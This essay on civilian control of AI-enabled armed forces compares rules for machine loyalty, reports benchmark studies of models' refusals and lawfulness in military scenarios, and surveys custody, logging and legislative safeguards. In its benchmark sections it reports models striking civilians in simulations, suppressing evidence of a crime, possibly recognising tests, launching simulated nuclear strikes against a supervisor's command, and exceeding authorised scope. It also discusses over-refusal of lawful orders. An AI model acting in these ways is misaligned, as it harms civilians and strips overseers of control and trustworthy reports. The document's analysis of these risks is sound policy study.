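| Obey the chain of command | The armed forces, under the constitution | Whoever maintains the list of authorised commanders | It obeys a usurper or ignores the real president |
| Obey the law | Legislators, then the lawyers and engineers who turn statutes into training | Parliament and the courts, but also whoever can retrain the model | It refuses a lawful order in battle or accepts a false legal argument |
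| Refuse listed acts | A legislature, a ministry or the supplier | The same body, or whoever can retrain the model | It permits a crime missing from the list or mistakes a lawful act for a listed one |

The first rule would be the most familiar to armed forces. It offers no protection against a criminal order from a lawful commander, and if the head of state's orders override everyone else's, it makes the machine loyal to one person. The machine also needs a way to identify the head of state. During the August 1991 coup, Soviet officers could leave the vice-president's nuclear terminal switched off while they waited to see who would win. A machine would have obeyed whoever was on its list, so an officer with access to the list could have decided the coup.

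The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors have developed the second rule, which they call law-following AI. *Law-Following AI 1* defines it as AI that rigorously complies with a set of human rules, interprets them by legal methods and treats them as if they applied to it the way they would to a person. Such an AI complies even if the person in charge doesn't want it to.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies the duty to refuse unlawful orders to AI agents that can do computer work as well as a human expert. It warns that agents without this constraint could endanger life, liberty and the rule of law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that officials should verify that an agent will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before they give it any government power.

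*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the central innovation of the law-following AI proposal as giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. A soldier's legal duties are backed by the threat of prison, but punishment can't deter a drone. Its duties have to work through its training, and whoever controls that training can weaken them.

The law can also be unclear when the machine has to act. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed the president four months after he declared martial law. A law-following machine sent to the National Assembly on the night of the decree would have had to predict the ruling. Forethought asks what an AI should do when authorities disagree about the law, or when it lacks the context to judge an order. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as only a first step that leaves many important questions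 unanswered.

AI forces might also obey rules they should not. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. If military models behaved the same way, they might treat a usurper's decrees as binding. A law-following army would also serve a dictator well, because he writes the law.

A government could avoid some of these problems by giving its machines a short list of forbidden acts, such as firing on the legislature, arresting its members or blocking an election. Commanders could take the list into account when planning, engineers could test each item thoroughly, and the public could know what was on it. The list would work better against coups than against war crimes, because whether an act is a war crime usually depends on details such as who was in a building. A careful plotter could also look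 for acts not on the list, such as cutting off the legislature's electricity.

A supplier can also write the list, as Anthropic did with its two prohibitions for the Pentagon. But that list lasts only as long as the company can defend it. The Tech Policy Press article *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* argues that even democratic governments can seize the property of a company that objects.

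### How models respond to unlawful requests

Language models usually refuse when someone openly asks for help with a war crime. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models from late 2024 and early 2025 on 322 prompts that broke rules of international humanitarian law, such as a question about how to disguise fighters as civilians. Refusal rates ranged from 88.8 per cent for Mistral Large to 100 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt was a single, obviously illegal question, and the models did worse when requests contained technical language or asked for computer code.

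Models are much less reliable when they have to notice the illegality themselves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models choose military actions for countries in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The third model, GPT-4o, had refused 98.8 per cent of the prompts in the test by Mavi and colleagues. A model can therefore refuse to discuss an illegal attack and still choose one when playing a commander.

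Newer models still have this problem. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The table gives six of the results. The first column of figures is the share of legal tests in which the model recommended something lawful.

| Model | Lawful recommendations | Refusals to answer |
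|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but gave slightly fewer lawful answers, so refusing more often did not make a model more lawful. The three commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union. Most violations occurred because the model did not recognise that a legal limit applied. The scores are somewhat uncertain because the judges were three AI models that were also being tested.

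The last two models in the table are small enough to run on a laptop. A drone that has lost its radio link has to rely on a model it carries, and it may not have room for a larger one. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B further to save memory, the share of its recommendations that were lawful fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. A ministry might therefore approve a model at headquarters because its recommendations are lawful, then send a compressed version to the front whose recommendations are lawful much less often.

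Soldiers have the opposite complaint, that models refuse too much. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions by US Army veterans, who chose realistic queries that a model was likely to refuse. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and they want such models to refuse nothing.

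*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found much rarer refusals when it tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The models typically answered 81 to 95 per cent of the questions correctly. Some still refused harmless questions, apparently because of words like "engage". The benchmark counts every refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for an exam about the rules. But an army that judges models only by such scores will prefer one that never refuses, and may not find out whether it would refuse an order to commit a massacre.

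A coup would involve requests for help in gaining power as well as for violence. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with requests from users who wanted to gain power at someone else's expense. The models refused 13.8 per cent of the requests when the loser was one person and 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society, so they gave at least some help with most attempts to take power from a society. Helping with such a request does not necessarily mean helping with a coup, because the requests did not say what means the user had in mind, and politicians lawfully compete for power all the time. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed the answers.

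A military AI model that had learned to recognise tests could pass an inspection and still obey a criminal order later. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which most of the 16 models tested suppressed evidence of a crime for a company's benefit. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI behaved well, but according to the paper, they may have trained on similar examples or recognised the test.

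AI products don't always follow their developers' written rules either. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, which covers civilian work, found that every agent did things its maker's policy forbids, at rates ranging from 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3.

None of these experiments tested whether a deployed military system would obey an unlawful order from its recognised commander. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has adopted language models far faster than anyone can test them. The experiments' results suggest that current models would refuse a crudely worded order to commit an atrocity but miss many crimes that look like routine operations, and an experienced plotter would make his order look like one.

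### Would people still be able to stop the machines?

Robots need fuel, ammunition, spare parts and working networks, and people provide all of these. A president who replaced his infantry with robots would still depend on mechanics and technicians, who could refuse to work. Forethought replies that AI could eventually replace these workers too, and that strikes would then have little effect. Replacing them would require automating much of the economy, which is a far bigger assumption than that robots could replace soldiers.

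But mechanics may act too late even if the economy still needs them. Martial law in South Korea lasted about six hours, and the Moscow coup three days. Drones that were already armed and charged could surround a parliament before they needed servicing. Technicians who could switch off the network would have much more influence on the first night than mechanics would.

Armed forces also have their own reasons to reject a machine with divided or personal loyalties. Generals want weapons that behave predictably, and few would welcome robots that let a president bypass them. An army is therefore less likely to accept machines with secret loyalties, and its officers have a motive to look for them. These motives protect much less against singular loyalty, because a machine that always obeys its commander can look reliable. In a war, generals could also accept weapons they would otherwise have spent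 years testing.

### When refusal weakens an elected government

Elected leaders could lose control of their forces if AI models refused lawful orders. When an officer refuses one, the minister can question him, replace him and put him on trial. If a model refuses one, every unit that runs it may stop at once, and engineers may need weeks to find out why. The people who wrote the model's rules would have blocked a government decision without being in the chain of command.

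Machines can also disobey by using force. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations with 12 models in which models carried out nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's command. The strikes were only simulated, and the models are no longer the most advanced. But AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in real incidents in 2026, so a system may itself hold control that nobody gave it.

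Even a well-written rule can fail the government it was meant to protect. Suppose a country forbids its machines to fire on its own soldiers, so that no president can use them to crush a mutiny against an illegal order. If rebel officers then marched on the capital with human troops, the machines would refuse the elected president's order to stop them, and the rebels would know this in advance.

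## How can civilian control be made real?

A rule that forbids machines from firing on a country's own soldiers could leave an elected president unable to stop a mutiny. Safeguards on older weapons have similar drawbacks, which governments have had since 1945 to learn about.

### Dividing custody

If different organisations hold the warheads, the missiles and the codes, none of them can use a weapon without help from another. This divided custody strengthens control over both the weapon and the means to enable it. It also slows a launch, because the organisations have to bring the parts together before anyone can fire.

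Civilian custody of nuclear weapons tends to erode because it delays their use, and armed forces press to remove that delay. The United States gave up most civilian custody within about fifteen years. India reportedly kept its nuclear cores with its civilian atomic agency for much longer, but a missile submarine must carry complete warheads on patrol, and India announced its first submarine deterrence patrol in 2018.

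The best evidence for divided custody is the Moscow coup of 1991, when no faction had everything it needed to use the weapons. But nobody is known to have tried to launch a missile, so the coup didn't show whether divided custody would have prevented a launch.

### Two people instead of one

The two-person rule makes misuse of a nuclear weapon depend on the willingness of two people. It requires two authorised people to be present whenever someone could tamper with a weapon or launch it. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, the key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn them all.

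Suppose that each of two officers would misuse a weapon with probability 1 in 1,000. If they decide independently, the chance that both would do it is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose that half of all would-be misusers could persuade, trick or threaten their partner into helping. The chance that the crew commander wants to misuse the weapon and gets his deputy to help is about

1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 2,000

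This is 500 times the first figure. If the deputy is just as persuasive, the chance that one of them succeeds is 1 in 1,000, the same as for an officer with no partner.

Making partners more independent can reduce the risk of misuse more than better screening. If screening halved the share of would-be misusers, the commander's figure would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. If instead only one would-be misuser in a hundred could win over his partner, the figure would fall to about 1 in 100,000. Commanders can make partners more independent by rotating them often or choosing them from different units.

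The second person can also delay a lawful order. The rule does not protect against a false order that looks genuine, because both officers receive the same message.

No government has reported an unauthorised nuclear launch. The two-person rule may be the reason, or very few people may have tried. There is better evidence that partners have failed to check each other. By Blair's account, the missile officers who slept on duty did so beside a colleague who let them. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that about 90 missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and kept quiet. Cheating on a test is much less serious than launching a missile, but the two-person rule relied on these officers to report one another.

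### Inspectors from outside

Inspections help leaders learn the state of their weapons, but they interrupt the unit's work. After the Minot flight, the Air Force made its nuclear inspections harder, and several wings failed them in the next two years. This suggests that units that were not ready had passed the earlier inspections, although a unit can also fail a new test because it hasn't learned what the inspectors want.

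An inspector from the same command as the unit has a reason to pass it, because a failure would embarrass his own superiors. A legislature's auditors have less reason to be lenient, but they know less about the work, and much of it is kept secret from them. Surprise visits make both kinds of inspection more informative, because the unit can't get one aircraft into perfect condition beforehand.

### Links that survive an attack

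A leader who can still reach his forces has less need to give them advance permission to fire. The United States keeps aircraft in service that can relay launch orders to submarines and fire Minuteman missiles by radio if the ground launch centres are gone. Surviving links also carry orders to stop, the kind of order Iran's 31 commands needed in 2026.

Communications links built to survive an attack are expensive but hardly reduce readiness. However, the people who run them can disable them. The KGB cut off Gorbachev's communications without damaging anything an enemy would have bombed, so a president's links also need protection from his own security service. Nobody has tested any of these systems in a nuclear war.

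### Punishing people afterwards

Dismissal and prosecution may make officers less willing to defy civilian leaders. Japan put nobody on trial after officers of its Kwantung Army murdered Zhang Zuolin in 1928, and officers of the same army seized Manchuria three years later. Japan executed the leaders of the 1936 revolt, and junior officers did not attempt another coup in Tokyo until August 1945. South Korea convicted Chun Doo-hwan in 1996, and many of its officers hesitated to enforce martial law in 2024. These cases fit the idea that punishment deters, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

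Punishment removes experienced commanders from an armed force, and officers who fear it may hide their mistakes. It also comes too late if an officer has already started a nuclear war. Civilian leaders can also misuse their power to dismiss officers. Field (2026) writes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that some American lawmakers see recent firings of top military leaders as politically motivated. If they are right, the officers who remain may conclude that disagreeing is dangerous.

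### Keeping track of military AI

A staff officer can change a targeting system in seconds, without opening a storage bunker or persuading a partner. Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to give leaders control over such changes. The table shows what is publicly known about the use of these controls, though armed forces may be doing more in secret.

| Measure | In use | Only proposed |
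|---|---|---|
| Register of systems with a responsible officer | The Pentagon keeps lists of AI projects | A legal duty to name a commander who answers for each use |
| Credentials that narrow as authority passes down | Commercial computing | Permission to attack |
| Approval of changes | The Pentagon tests new versions of some models | Outside approval for each change of targeting threshold |
| Logs held outside the unit | Public logs of website certificates | Records of targeting decisions |
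| Several independent suppliers | The Pentagon has agreements with several AI companies | Comparing their models' answers before a strike |

A register would tell a minister which systems a unit has and whom to ask about them. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that existing technical protocols can prove that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering every agent to an identified person (in an armed force, an "accountable officer"), checking its actions against legal rules as it runs, and cancelling its authority when necessary. They list empirical testing among the open questions, so it is too early to say whether their design would work in a war.

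Senator Adam Schiff introduced a narrower plan, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June 2026. It would make a "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. A general would then have a strong reason to ask what thresholds his staff were using. But if he commands hundreds of systems, he may know little about any of them, and the staff officer who lowered a threshold might escape blame.

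Narrowing credentials would let each level of command pass on only authority it already has. Suppose a general may authorise attacks on 50 vehicles in a province over 24 hours. A colonel under him could permit a drone to attack five vehicles in one valley for one hour, but he could not permit it to attack 60 vehicles or to attack in a second province.

Google engineers described a credential of this kind, called a macaroon, in 2014. The issuer signs it with a secret key. Any holder can add a limit and use the old signature to compute a new signature that covers it. The holder then passes on the credential with only the new signature, and the recipient can't remove the limit because he can't recover the old signature from the new one.

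Credentials can also expire. Iranian commanders apparently still had a standing order to attack ships after their government signed the agreement of June 2026. If their permission had lapsed every week, somebody would have had to renew it after the signing. But a unit cut off by jamming would lose its permission just when it needed to defend itself.

Schiff's bill takes a similar approach to drones. A drone that lost contact could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This would prevent some mistakes, but an enemy could jam the drone's radio to protect any target the operator had not yet selected.

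A rule on changes could require someone outside the unit to approve a new model or a lower threshold. As with two-person rules, an approver who shares the unit's wish for more targets adds little protection. The rule should also cover data. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report the technology scholar Kevin Baker's argument that outdated information led the Maven system to target the school in Minab. The building had been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound until 2016 at the latest. If Baker is right, testing a new model would not have prevented the strike, but requiring someone to recheck old entries might have.

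If Ukraine's defence ministry insisted on approving every new radio frequency that its drone workshops use, it would lose drones and soldiers to the delay. It could let units choose frequencies and still require approval for any change to how a drone chooses targets, although engineers don't always keep the two separate in the code.

Logs are harder to falsify if each entry includes a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before it. Anyone who alters an old entry then breaks its link to every later one. If the unit sends the latest fingerprint to an outside office every hour, it can't rewrite its records without the office noticing. It can still omit an event when it first writes the log, as the wing at Udorn omitted the truth from its official reports. Schiff's bill would require records of target data, the software's logic and what operators did, but that clause doesn't specify who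 should keep them.

Using several suppliers gives a government an alternative if one company withdraws. It also lets an officer compare two models' assessments of the same target, which helps only if the models make different mistakes. Models from different companies can have the same blind spots. In the WARBENCH tests, for example, the three commercial models all refused questions about the same conflict.

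### The American defence bill for 2027

Congress sets much of American military policy in an annual defence authorisation act. In early December 2026, the act for fiscal year 2027 had not passed, so none of its AI provisions were law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had gone furthest. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's June draft would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law. The draft keeps the Pentagon directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The committee also urged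 the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking these systems. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which would leave it with fewer staff even as it took on more inspections.

Supporters want a law partly because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and should change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He had a practical argument, since enemies and technology change quickly and a statute is slow to amend. But a safeguard does little to constrain officials who can revise it whenever it becomes inconvenient. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that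 Senator Mark Kelly's provision in the draft would effectively override President Trump's June order to revise the directive.

The draft never reached a vote in the full Senate because Democrats blocked debate on it on 14 July, citing the war with Iran and the size of the budget. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, that version would set up a programme to report and fix AI failures across the department. The Senate draft has a similar provision, so incident reporting probably has the best chance of becoming law.

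Democrats then won both chambers in November, leaving the outgoing Congress to finish the bill. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders had agreed to attach limits on chip sales to China and that the final text could appear within days. It was not yet public whether that text would include the rules on human judgment.

### Rules on nuclear decisions

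The Senate draft would also forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Existing American law is weaker. The defence act of December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it attached no penalty.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. Britain, France and the United States had promised more in 2022, committing to human control and involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. That wording also covers the warnings and assessments a leader receives. Russia did not join either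 statement.

A ban on AI making the final decision would still allow a president to receive an attack warning generated by software. The Senate draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. None of these rules specifies which humans must decide. The Soviet Perimeter system would have satisfied the Lima statement because three or four duty officers in a bunker made the final decision.

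Rules for other autonomous weapons are further off. In November 2026, 128 countries agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" an agreement on them by 2028. Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that summarises press reports, says some governments rejected the word "negotiate". Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but decisions at the Geneva talks require every country's consent. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

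### What if the leader gives the unlawful order?

Most of these measures make armed forces more responsive to the person at the top, whatever that person wants. Credentials whose permissions narrow at each lower level of command all originate with one authority. A minister can use logs to see which officers hesitated as well as which ones ignored the rules. If South Korea's president had had a live record of every approval in December 2024, he would have seen which colonel was holding up the helicopters and might have replaced him within minutes. In Feaver's formula, better monitoring deters officers from quietly obstructing a coup as well as from bombing without permission.

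Legislators often write rules as if the danger came only from below the commander. Schiff's bill would require a commander's review before a system takes certain actions, including "actions contravening applicable law". He surely didn't mean to let a commander approve a crime, but the clause doesn't cover what should happen if the commander wants the crime committed.

The usual answer is to divide control among the branches of government. The executive would command the forces. The legislature would decide what the weapons may never do, pay for them and receive copies of their logs. Courts would settle disputes about the law. Software could enforce part of this division by requiring a digital key to change the weapons' basic rules. Engineers can split such a key into three shares, one for each branch, so that any two unlock it. A president could then direct the forces day to day but would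 need the agreement of another branch to change those rules.

Similar proposals exist for nuclear weapons. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman suggested that, before a first strike, the secretary of defense should certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general should certify that it was legal. The president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. Some members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war, but it has never passed.

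Legislatures and courts start from a weak position. Slocombe found that no country had acquired nuclear weapons after a meaningful public debate, and he called the courts' role in nuclear matters "all but non-existent". Members of Congress can ask the companies that supply the software for more information. But according to Banner and Backbone, a new executive order requires federal contractors to tell the White House about such inquiries, which may make some contractors more careful about what they say.

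Speed is the greater problem, because a missile can cross between continents in about 30 minutes. South Korea's National Assembly took about two and a half hours to vote down martial law, which is very fast for a legislature, and the Constitutional Court took four months to remove the president.

Congress has been even slower to act on Iran. In early December, nine months after the war began, senators were still negotiating a limit on it. Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026) describes an amendment that would cut off money for offensive operations but allow American forces to defend themselves. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, called it "a fiction" because the administration already classed everything it did against Iran as defensive. Nixon did the same in 1972, when he wanted preventive bombing to still be called "protective reaction".

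Governments can reduce the problem by separating decisions that must be made within minutes from those that can wait. Changes to a targeting threshold, a list of authorised commanders or a machine's forbidden acts don't have to be made within half an hour, so they could require the consent of more than one branch of government. A nuclear first strike in peacetime could also wait for that consent. Retaliation might not be able to wait, so a president would need a faster procedure for it. He could avoid the slower procedure by claiming that an attack was under way, and the people around him would have only minutes to check the claim.
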